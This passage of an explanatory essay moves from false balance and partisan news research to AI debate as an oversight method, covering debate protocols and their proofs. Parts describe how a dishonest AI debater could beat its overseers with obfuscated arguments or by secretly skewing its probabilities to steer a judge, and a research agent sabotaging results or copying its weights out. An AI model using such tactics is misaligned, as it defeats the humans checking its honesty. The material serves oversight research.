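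The worry is reasonable, because similar majorities of experts can rest on very different evidence. The climate claim is based on well-tested physics and decades of measurements. The claim about Europe compares two futures, only one of which anyone will observe. A count of experts doesn't reveal this difference, so a good weight-of-evidence statement should also explain the basis for their confidence.

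Under Dunwoody's approach, reporters describe where experts stand and don't have to decide who is right. This works well for climate science and for the questions put to Koehler's economists, where someone has already counted expert opinions. Most disputes have no such count, so a reporter has to judge who qualifies as an expert and then ask enough of them.

Experts can also be wrong. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused many of them. The two later won a Nobel Prize. A reporter at the time could have accurately described them as a small minority with interesting new evidence. That would have served readers better than ignoring them or presenting the profession as evenly split, provided that later reports kept up with the evidence. *Partial to being impartial?* (2024) argues that complaints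 about false balance at the BBC treat science as an exception, and that giving in to them would put science beyond journalistic scrutiny. Banning dissenters could have that effect, but reporters who state where experts stand can still question their methods, funding and conclusions.

In Cook's experiment, information about the consensus lowered trust in climate scientists among strong supporters of free markets. Leaving dissenters out of the news altogether might alienate these people further and send some of them to one-sided outlets, though the experiment didn't test this.

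The philosopher Gerken (2020) sees a conflict between balanced and reliable science reporting, and proposes limits on both that depend on scientific justification. A simple test follows from the argument about what audiences infer. Equal time is right if a listener who knows nothing about the subject would draw a true conclusion from the format alone.

An election debate passes, because she correctly infers from equal time that both people are serious candidates. Equal time isn't evidence that their claims are true, so a false claim about hospitals still needs correcting. News Literacy Matters gives a developing story with disputed facts as another proper use of balance, and this passes because nobody yet knows the answer. A debate on the minimum wage between two of Koehler's economists also passes. The Cambridgeshire debate fails, but it would have passed if the station had asked which climate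 measures the government should put first.

That question depends partly on values, as many political disputes do, so expert agreement about facts cannot settle it. Another of Koehler's lopsided statements was that letting taxis charge more at busy times makes consumers better off; 86% of the economists agreed and 4% disagreed. The dissenter whose comment he used thought the pricing was "probably a good policy" but objected that some people would lose. A broadcaster could fairly give equal time to both sides of a debate about whether the gains justify those losses, as long as it told listeners how much economists agree about the effects.

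## Partisan outlets and the demand for one-sided news

People who get all their news from one partisan outlet hear a single advocate, which is the opposite problem to false balance. The outlet can slant its news without reporting anything false, by choosing and wording facts so that they favour one side.

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, imagine two newspapers covering an official report that unemployment has risen from 6.1% to 6.3%. One runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate but not the old one, quotes an economist who blames the government and prints a photograph of a queue for benefits. The other runs "Turnaround in Sight", says that unemployment rose by just 0.2 points but omits the new rate, and quotes a strategist who thinks it is a good time to buy shares. Neither mentions that an equally respectable authority might disagree with the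 one it quotes.

### Why slant can pay

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers dislike news that conflicts with their beliefs, but they also dislike slant, because it takes effort to see through. A newspaper that receives data *d* and sells to readers who believe *b* pleases them most by reporting a weighted average, *wb* + (1 − *w*)*d*. The weight *w* rises with how much readers enjoy confirmation and falls with how much they dislike slant.

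Suppose *w* is one half, and the papers score the economy on a scale where zero is neutral. The latest data give a score of +0.4. The table shows what the papers report.

| Readers' beliefs | One paper | Two competing papers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone believes +1 | +0.7 | +0.7 and +0.7, at a lower price |
| Spread evenly from −1 to +1 | +0.2 | −0.55 and +0.95 |

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, competition makes news cheaper but no more accurate when readers agree with each other. They expect this for news about foreign affairs and crime. When readers disagree, a single paper that wants to sell to all of them slants towards the middle. Two papers slant towards opposite positions, each more extreme than any reader's, because similar papers have to compete on price, while papers that are far apart can both charge more.

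Someone who reads both papers can recover the facts by comparing the details, though averaging the two reports would give her +0.2, which is wrong. The optimistic paper has left out only bad news and the pessimistic one only good news, so together they have printed everything. She is in the same position as the listener who heard both bus-lane advocates without a time limit. Comparing the papers works only if they omit facts without inventing any, and if they lean in opposite directions. When all readers share a belief, both papers omit the same facts.

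Outlets can also have a reason to slant their news when readers only want the truth. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro assume that readers don't know which outlets are competent. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that crime is falling in her city. She thinks a new outlet is equally likely to be reliable, meaning always right about such things, or no better than a coin toss. If it reports that crime is falling, she should raise the probability that it is reliable from 50% to about 62%. If it reports that crime is rising, she should lower it to about 29%. An outlet that isn't sure of its evidence therefore has a reason to report what she already expects.

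An outlet has less reason to tell readers what they expect if they will soon learn the truth. A weather forecaster who does this may be proved wrong the next morning, but readers of war reporting may never find out what happened. Competition can reduce slant in this model, because a rival may publish the truth and damage the outlet's reputation. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, competition for divided readers increases slant and helps only those who read more than one paper.

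Both models are about the number of firms. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) point out in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* that this is several steps away from the idea that beliefs converge on the truth when people hear and defend more points of view. Mill wanted people to hear the other side. When two newspapers have separate audiences, the market has a second view, but each paper's readers may still hear only one.

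Fear of losing an audience can push an outlet from slanting the news to airing false claims. In 2023 Fox News paid $787.5 million to settle a defamation suit by Dominion, a maker of voting machines. Court filings included messages in which Fox hosts and executives privately dismissed claims that the 2020 election had been stolen, while worrying that viewers were leaving for Newsmax, a rival channel further to the right. Comparing outlets to find omitted facts is much harder for readers if some outlets also make things up.

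### Fox News and the vote

In 2000, 37.5% of Fox News viewers called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of non-viewers. Fox may have persuaded some of them, or Republicans may have chosen Fox. To separate these explanations, researchers need cases where some people see more of the channel for reasons unrelated to their politics.

*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) used the channel's uneven spread to estimate its effect on voting. Fox News launched in October 1996 and had to persuade cable companies one by one to carry it, so by November 2000 it was available in some towns and not in similar towns nearby. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 where Fox was available. The towns that got Fox had not been moving towards the Republicans in the two previous elections, which makes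 it less likely that they were becoming more conservative anyway. Nationally, the effect was worth about 200,000 votes, in an election where George W. Bush's winning margin in Florida was a few hundred votes.

DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox persuaded between 3% and 28% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear who counts as a viewer. In one sample, about 17% of people said they had watched Fox in the past week, but only 3.5% recorded at least half an hour of it in a diary. If the audience was smaller, Fox must have persuaded a larger share of it to produce the same number of extra votes. Some of those votes came from people who would otherwise not have voted.

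Viewers who knew about the slant and fully allowed for it would not have shifted on average. DellaVigna and Kaplan considered whether people were still learning how biased the new channel was. If so, the effect should have faded as they learned, but it was no smaller in 2004.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the towns the earlier data listed as lacking Fox on cable in 2000 did have it. With more accurate records, the estimated effect fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

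Their own method used the order of channels. People watch a channel more if it is number 25 on their cable box than if it is number 65, and Fox's number depended largely on when it joined each local system and which slots were free. A typical difference in position led people to watch about 2.5 more minutes of Fox a week, and this raised the Republican vote share among them by 0.3 points. For MSNBC, a more liberal channel, the estimate was close to zero but imprecise. Fox's cable position did not predict how an area had voted in 1996 or how much Fox its satellite subscribers watched, although those subscribers would have shared their neighbours' tastes.

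Martin and Yurukoglu then used a model of viewing and voting to estimate what would have happened without Fox. The Republican share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The later figures are much less secure than the 0.3-point estimate because, as Yurukoglu explained to the American Economic Association, they come from scaling up the effects of small changes in viewing. The 2008 figure is a large effect to infer from a few minutes of viewing a week, since it implies that Barack Obama would have won by about 20 points instead of seven without Fox.

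The same model suggests that Fox would have attracted more viewers with a more centrist slant. In 2008 the gain would have been about 35 minutes a week per person, on top of roughly an hour. This seems to count against the idea that Fox was only giving its audience what it wanted. But the slant may still have raised profits, because cable companies, whose fees made up 64% of the channel's revenue in 2015, may pay more for a channel that differs from the others. That would fit Mullainathan and Shleifer's account of why competitors adopt different slants. The estimate also assumes that CNN and MSNBC would not have changed their own slants in response.

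### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

The voting studies show that an advocate can persuade an audience, but they provide little evidence about what the audience fails to learn. The political scientists Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, investigated this with an experiment in September 2020, shortly before the presidential election. Fortune (2022) reports that it involved 763 people who usually watched about 14 hours of Fox a week. The researchers paid a random subset to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week for a month. The pay was $15 an hour, and 92% of participants were Republicans, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022).

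Yale Alumni Magazine reports that, compared with the other participants, those paid to watch CNN were 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They also became more critical of Donald Trump and more aware of bias at Fox. According to Columbia Journalism Review, they did not become less Republican, and their views on race, climate change and policing did not change.

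These results match the differences in coverage. CNN spent much more time on the severity of the pandemic and described postal voting as largely secure. Fox played down the pandemic, called postal voting vulnerable to fraud and implied that Biden wanted to defund the police. Broockman and Kalla call this partisan coverage filtering, where each channel chooses what to report according to whether it helps its own side. Two people who reason equally well will then reach different conclusions because they have heard different facts. Viewers can allow for what a channel leaves out only if they have some idea of what it is, and a month of watching CNN seems to have given Fox viewers a better idea.

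CNN also filters the news, so participants' beliefs did not necessarily become more accurate when they moved towards its coverage. They did on police funding, since Biden had publicly opposed defunding the police. The researchers did not pay CNN viewers to watch Fox, so the experiment can't show what those viewers were missing. Participants were also free to keep watching Fox, and some recorded it for later, so CNN did not completely replace it.

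Most participants went back to Fox when the payments ended. Kalla told Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive, but that many of the effects seemed to have faded.

### Persuasion and choice

Partisan news would have few people to persuade if everyone watched only channels they already agreed with. Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson found in *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013) that partisan programmes had weaker effects when participants in experiments could switch to entertainment, as they can at home. Experiments that make everyone watch the same clip therefore probably overstate the effect on the whole public.

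But viewers do not choose channels by politics alone. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, argue that other features of partisan channels attract people, who then form a habit of watching even though they don't fully share the slant. Their views can therefore still shift towards it. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, watching Fox makes a viewer more conservative, which makes Fox more appealing to her, so she watches more of it. They estimate that cable news could account for about two-thirds of the growth in polarisation among the American public over the period, although that growth was small.

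The CNN experiment also suggests that both matter. Viewers learned from the other side when someone paid them to watch it, and most stopped watching when the payments ended. Broockman told Poynter (2022) that partisan media has power partly because "its consumers don't want to watch alternatives".

Some of this reluctance may come from misjudging the other side's outlets. Peterson and Kagalwala, in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, find that people rarely see these outlets and judge them by inaccurate stereotypes, and that exposure can improve their opinion. Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, encouraged people in Türkiye to use online news from across the political divide for seven months. Participants read more of the outlets they were assigned and showed some ideological moderation. This test lasted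 much longer than the month of CNN, and took place in a country where people have more reason to distrust media aligned with the state.

### Hostile argument on television

Many political programmes put both sides on air but have them shout at each other. The political scientist Diana Mutz, with Byron Reeves, tested how this affects viewers in three laboratory experiments published in 2005. Actors played rival candidates on a mock talk show. They made the same arguments in each version, but were polite in one and interrupted, raised their voices and rolled their eyes in the other. People who watched the rude version trusted politicians and the political system less.

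Mutz followed this with *Effects of "In-Your-Face" Television Discourse on Perceptions of a Legitimate Opposition* (2007), in which she also varied how close the camera was. Televised debate made viewers more aware of the reasons behind views they rejected, as Mill would have hoped. But rudeness and close-ups made those views seem less legitimate. Mutz argues that a close-up makes the conflict feel more intense because it puts a hostile stranger's face at a distance people normally reserve for those they know well.

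A viewer can therefore end up knowing the other side's arguments better but respecting them less. Broadcasters have little reason to make the exchanges more polite, because viewers also found the rude ones more entertaining. The experiments used invented candidates and short programmes, so real viewers with long-standing loyalties may react differently. The experiments also measured respect and trust, and a viewer who loses respect for an opponent might still judge a particular factual claim correctly.

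### A debater without an opponent

Ellis and Hovagimian complain that school debaters start from the conclusion and work backwards, which is also a fair description of a partisan outlet. Viewers learn nothing about an event from a conclusion they could have predicted before it happened, though the reported facts are still evidence. The same is true of Yudkowsky's clever arguer.

The comparison with debating fails because a partisan presenter can talk for an hour without an answer, to an audience that chose the programme and can leave if it hears something unwelcome. In a debate, an opponent replies within minutes and the judge has to listen. A debater may also have to argue the other side in a later round, whereas a presenter usually defends the same side every night.

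If 15 minutes of preparation can shift a debater's beliefs, years of one-sided broadcasting might well shift a presenter's more, though none of these studies measured that. The Dominion messages suggest that it doesn't always happen, since some people at Fox still privately doubted the claims while the channel was broadcasting them.

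## Debate between AI systems as a method of oversight

In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, each speaker, unlike a partisan presenter, faces an opponent who gains by exposing its mistakes. The argument is meant to end at a claim small enough for the judge to check.

The two debaters are copies of the AI system in training. The judge picks a winner, whose reward equals the loser's penalty. After training, users can ask the system for an answer without running a debate. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both copies whenever both are honest, but decided against it because the two could then agree on a lie.

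### From a large question to a small one

In one of their examples, a judge wants to know where to go on holiday. The first debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the second, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she concedes. Neither has mentioned the beaches or the price of flights, because a debate follows only one line of argument. The judge has to trust that each debater picked their strongest line. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost even if Hawaii was the best choice, because Bob only had to show that Bali was better than Alaska, her first answer.

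Counting primes gives a simple example of this narrowing. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but Alice says there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half, and claims four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows there are only two in the second half, so he challenges that claim. Alice splits that range, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the second claim, and Alice claims one prime in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16. Bob challenges the last pair. Alice now has to say that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is three times five.

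Alice could choose where to put her false count, but she could not avoid giving one. If she had said six and counted honestly, Bob would have had nothing to challenge. Each round halves the range, so 16 numbers take four rounds and a million take about 20. The judge only has to add two numbers in each round and check one number at the end.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and argued for different digits, one of them correct. The judge, a program trained to recognise digits from a few pixels, saw only the six pixels that the debaters took turns revealing. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. Accuracy after a debate fell to 74.4% if the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to a particular wrong digit at the start. The honest debater therefore had an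 advantage in this game, where neither side could fake a pixel.

### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to estimate how far debate could extend the range of problems a judge can decide. The theory classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. Work counts as manageable if it grows like the square or cube of the problem's size, but not if it doubles with every extra digit in the input.

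A judge working alone can settle only problems that take a manageable amount of work. If an AI system offers her a solution, she can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as sudokus. If a second system can attack the solution, she can settle questions such as whether a player has a move that beats every reply. Each further round extends the range of problems she can settle. When the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, she can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains everything a computer could solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it took. For instance, an amateur who watches two perfect players finish a game of Go can tell who had the winning position at the start by counting the final score.

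The proof assumes that both debaters play optimally, always making the best possible move, and have unlimited computing power to find it. In the prime example, Bob had to know the right count for each half. No computer could count the primes below a number with hundreds of digits, so a real Bob would not know which half to challenge. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) adds that a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. In chess, for example, perfect play exists but nobody knows it.

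If the theory applied directly, longer debates should help with harder questions. In a small experiment with school maths problems, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant difference between two-turn and four-turn debates. They suggest the problems may have been too simple to need the extra turns.

### How the rules differ from a school contest

School debaters draw their side by lot. In the 2018 proposal, debaters choose their own answers and can both choose the right one, so neither has to defend a falsehood, although many experiments assign the answers so that one debater is known to be arguing for a false one. Once a debater has answered, though, she is as committed to her answer as a student is to an assigned side. The Hawaii rule penalizes her for changing her mind, which gives her a reason to hide later doubts, so she can safely express doubt only at the start. Irving and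 colleagues want judges to reward a debater who says the question is too hard and successfully defends that view, but they note that debate would be useless if that response always won.

School debates and debates between AI systems also treat mistakes differently. Some school contests count any argument the opponents fail to answer as true, so a team has to answer every one. An AI debater can ignore most of what its opponent says and win by exposing one false statement. Without this rule, the debate could not narrow to a single dispute, because a debater caught in a lie would fall back on its other arguments. But a judge may find the rule hard to follow. If Bob makes one moving argument and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, the judge may still believe Bob.

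The rule also suits some questions better than others. A case built on 30 imperfect studies will probably contain an error, and one error shouldn't defeat it. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters say how confident they are in each point, which school ballots don't require. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it.

A made-up statistic can survive a school debate if the other team misses it, but an AI debate should end with something the judge can check for herself, such as a line in a document. That only works if the debaters can show her evidence they cannot fake. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody reveals the coin.

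### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes, who had been working on debate with Paul Christiano, described how a dishonest debater can win even when its opponent knows it is lying. The debater makes an obfuscated argument, which is so large or tangled that nobody, including the debater, can efficiently find its flaw.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one range contains a factor. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and widely used encryption relies on how hard they are to find. Bob therefore can't tell which range to challenge, and he loses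 if he picks one with no factor in it.

Bob could win this debate by showing the judge his test, if the rules let him make an argument of his own. Other questions may have no such test. Suppose Alice gives an argument with 1,000 steps, and Bob says that one is wrong but he can't tell which. If the judge rules against him for failing to name it, Alice can win with any false argument as long as she hides the error well enough. If the judge rules for him, he can defeat any long argument, true or false, by making the same claim. A better-informed judge wouldn't help unless she could find the flaw herself.

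This undermines the claim that a lie is harder to tell than to refute. Alice needs very little computing power to divide the numbers into ranges, but Bob would need an impossible amount to answer her. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem arose unplanned in Barnes's experiments, so training might well produce it in AI systems too.

### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to make Alice write out everything. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) call their method in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* doubly efficient because it limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's.

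In the simplest case, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to one, and the judge checks that step. Bob can find a mistake because each step is small and he can see all of them. Alice can no longer win with the prime number, because she would have to write out more divisions than any computer could perform.

The method can also handle steps that depend on human judgement, where people may disagree. Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes to the next small question. She and Bob each contribute a random number, so that neither can rig the outcome, and the two numbers together determine whether the recorded answer is yes or no. The next step builds on that answer. Bob may stop the debate at any step to dispute Alice's probability. The judge then asks people that question repeatedly, and Bob wins if Alice's probability is too far from the share of yes answers.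 If Bob never stops the debate, the last answer stands.

The guarantee is that an honest debater can always succeed with a manageable amount of work, even if the opponent does exponentially more. It requires that a complete argument exist that is short enough to write out and made of steps people can judge. The final answer also must not be too sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. The first condition is demanding. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare it to making a programmer explain how and why every piece of a program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

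The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. In the version set out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), the formula requires about 20 million judgements of the one disputed question, even in the easiest case it covers. Numbers this large make a proof simpler. An experimenter would use far fewer judgements, but the proof would then no longer guarantee the result.

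### Giving probabilities to the parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to the older idea of following a single line of argument, but Bob (the "estimator") now estimates how likely each part of the argument made by Alice (the "prover") is to be true, rather than finding the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few smaller ones that would settle it.
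3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. Alice gains if these imply that his earlier estimate was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process until they reach a question that a person can answer. That answer decides the last reward.

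Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, only one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can be certain that the whole claim is false and still give each part a 90% chance of being true, because each is equally likely to be the false one. To earn much, Alice has to find an estimate that is badly wrong. She can't, because whichever part she picks is probably true, and Bob is then off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same thing in the next round, he'll be off by about one point.

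But Bob could say the same about ten true parts. An honest Alice can beat him only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. For example, suppose Alice argues that most studies support a drug because two-thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, so *ρ* is 4. If a proof needs all ten of its steps, *ρ* is 10, and a 10% doubt about each step can add up to certainty that the proof fails.

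Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a stable argument, whose parts she can judge correctly, can earn a reward against any Bob. If Alice is dishonest, a Bob with more computing power can limit her average reward to roughly what her share of correct answers deserves. The extra power he needs can be large when the argument has many parts, because the formula for his work includes a factor that reaches about a billion with ten parts. If a true claim has no stable argument, the method errs on the side of rejecting it. The guarantee covers Alice's average over many questions, not each answer. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error.

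Those three, with Brown-Cohen, have since produced a simpler method. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into parts and says whether each is true. If her argument is too sensitive to mistakes in the parts, Bob points this out and she loses. Otherwise he picks a part at random, favouring those that matter most, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the claim they have reached. Bob doesn't need to know which part is false. If Alice's first answer is wrong, he has at least a 1 in *ρ* chance of picking a false part in each round.

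The table applies this to three false arguments with 99 parts at every level, each debated through three levels.

| Alice's argument | False parts needed to overturn it | Chance that Bob picks one | Chance of catching her after three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers agree, so most do | 17 | About 1 in 4 | About 1 in 59 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, so most do | 1 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
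| All 99 steps of a proof are right | 1 | 1 in 99 | About 1 in 970,000 |

About 175 repeated debates would give a 95% chance of catching the lie in the first row, while examining everything would mean checking about 970,000 claims. A sensible limit on sensitivity would disqualify the other two arguments at once, even if they were true.

This guarantee covers each question individually, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The guarantee still requires an honest Alice to have a stable argument and to know the right answer to every part. Li and colleagues also prove that no other method that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers can do substantially better. Going further would require assumptions about how people judge.

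The 2023 method can handle a proof that depends on every step, as long as Alice can write it out, while the newer methods can handle arguments too long to write out if the conclusion still holds when a few steps are wrong. Neither approach works for an argument that is too long to write out and can fail because of a few mistakes. A claim that a very large program has no security holes may need such an argument, because a single hole makes the claim false and nobody can list every way of attacking the program.

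### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits, or single zeros and ones, a judge must read to reach the right verdict. In a procedure called cross-examination, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, each of which combines two earlier results. Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, Alice's result for that step and the two earlier results it combines, then checks whether her result follows from them.

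Pointing to one step in a million takes 20 bits, because 20 yes-or-no choices can distinguish just over a million possibilities. The judge therefore reads 23 bits in all. For a harder problem, Alice and Bob first hold a full debate. Alice then writes out the computation the judge would have used to decide the debate, and Bob looks for a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for every problem in PSPACE, and that the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's size.

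A question a million bits long needs at least about 20 queries if every bit matters. One paper on debate says that about 20 are enough however complex the problem, but its own formula gives 43 for a computation with a trillion steps, which is still remarkably few.

The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge's task stays this small when the debaters have realistic limits or are actual language models. The judge's last step is also much simpler than most human judgements. The judge checks that two numbers combine to give a third, whereas deciding whether a medical trial supports a claim can take an afternoon, even if a few bits are enough to identify the trial.

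### Choosing among true claims

Holland and colleagues use an example to show that a correct verdict doesn't determine which evidence a debater uses to reach it. Two AI systems debate whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. One of them, Alice, can prove this with honest evidence of rust, cracks or overloading. If she also has the goal of getting the judge to blame the bridge's owners, she can choose the evidence that points to neglected maintenance.

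This evidence is selective, but an opponent might not correct it the way the "yes" advocate corrected the "no" advocate in the bus lane debate. Bob's reward depends only on whether the judge thinks the bridge is unsafe, so he has no reason to bring up who was to blame.

Holland and colleagues model a debater as having a task objective, which is to win, and a latent objective, which is to affect the judge in some other way. A strategy is admissible if it keeps the chance of winning above a chosen level. The threat is that the debater will pick the admissible strategy that best serves the latent objective. They analyse the case where the latent objective is to reveal something the judge didn't ask about, such as whether the owners neglected the bridge, and measure how many bits of information the debate conveys about it.

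They apply this to doubly-efficient debate, where Alice states a probability at every step. She estimates these from samples, so small errors are normal. A scheming Alice adds a small amount to every figure if the owners neglected the bridge and subtracts it if they did not. Bob can't distinguish this from ordinary error at any single step, but the pattern becomes visible over many. In the same way, one toss reveals almost nothing about whether a coin lands heads 51% or 49% of the time, but after 10,000 tosses, checking whether heads outnumber tails identifies the coin correctly about 98% of the time.

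Holland and colleagues find a range of small adjustments that change Alice's chance of winning by less than about 1.5 percentage points. The information she reveals grows at least in proportion to the number of steps in the debate and to the square of the adjustment, until there is nothing left to reveal. If the adjustment is too large, Bob will notice and she will probably lose.

In their version of the protocol, the largest adjustment guaranteed to be safe for Alice is at most 1 in 2,400. At that size, the square of the adjustment times the number of steps reaches one only after nearly six million steps. The leak may therefore be slow in practice, though the theorem doesn't give the exact rate. The model also measures how much Alice reveals about the owners, not whether it misleads anyone, and what she reveals may be true. Holland and colleagues mention a measure of how far the judge's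 beliefs move towards a chosen target, which would be closer to the worry about the bridge, but they don't analyse it.

As a partial remedy, they let Bob object when Alice's figures have leaned in one direction over a run of recent steps, since honest errors tend to cancel out. With this rule, an Alice whose lean is large enough to detect wins at most 1 debate in 150. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, slightly less than the two-thirds guaranteed before. A longer run exposes a smaller lean, but it has to be longer than 256 steps to catch any lean in the range that was previously safe, and the judge has to check the whole run. The rule doesn't stop a lean too small to detect, or a debater who influences the judge by choosing which true claims to make.

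### From a winning debater to a safe system

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developers train the agent through debate. The safety case then rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debating, being good at debating means that it is mostly honest, it will stay honest during use, and the setting can tolerate some errors.

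The theory of debate mainly supports the second claim, and only if human judges do not make systematic errors at the points where debates end. The first claim depends on training. An agent that never tries a certain kind of argument will never learn whether that kind of argument wins, so the sketch requires some guarantee that the agent has explored enough. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* identifies the same gap between the existence of a winning strategy and the ability to find it.

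For the third claim, the sketch proposes continuing training while the agent is in use, because an agent that was honest in training might behave differently when its work changes. The developers must therefore keep paying for debates and judges for as long as they use the agent.

The fourth claim limits where developers could rely on such an argument. Even if the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds, it allows the agent to answer a small share of questions wrongly. A research team can recover from a few false results if colleagues repeat the important experiments, but it might not recover from one wrong answer about whether a command is safe to run, if that command would copy the agent's weights to a computer outside the company.

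## Whether AI debaters should be assigned a side

Debaters in the 2018 proposal pick their own answers, but most later experiments assign the answers, so one model has to defend an answer the researchers know to be wrong. In other designs, a model picks its answer and a critic argues against that answer. These designs measure different things, and a model would learn different things from each if developers used the verdict as a training reward.

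Assigning sides gives researchers more falsehoods to study. If a model picks the right answer to 95 questions out of 100 and chooses its own side, the judge has only five mistakes to catch. When sides are assigned, one debater defends a wrong answer in every debate. But a falsehood that a model defends on request may differ from one it would have chosen. Letting the model choose shows how well the judge catches the model's real mistakes, which may well be on questions that mislead the judge too.

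If a model is trained to win debates and its side is always assigned, it can't win more often by preferring the truth. It can only get better at defending the answer it receives. Suppose the side with the right answer wins 70% of debates. Then 30 of every 100 verdicts reward the defence of a false answer. If the model can choose its answer, and its opponent takes the other one, it wins 70% of the time by choosing the right answer and 30% by choosing the wrong one, so the reward favours the right answer. But on any question where the judge tends to prefer the wrong answer, the same reward trains the model to give it.

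### Human experts and a lone consultant

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as stand-ins for AI systems that could argue better than those available at the time. Of the 19 participants, 12 were on New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and defended assigned answers to a hard question about it. The judge could not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations verified by software. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue, though each further round slightly lowered her score.

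Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. A coin toss decided whether the consultant argued for the right answer. They meant this to imitate the worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the person giving feedback can't tell true from false.

Judges were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies, and the debates were shorter. The researchers estimate that a judge could not have done much better than 92.5%, because some questions were flawed or ambiguous. In just over half of the mistaken verdicts after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent in a debate would have a reason to produce.

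When GPT-4 replaced the humans, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

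The comparison between the human groups is imperfect because the researchers introduced consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, and the participants changed over that period. The result for AI debaters is also out of date, because in 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models did help weaker judges with the same kind of question.

### Letting the model pick its answer

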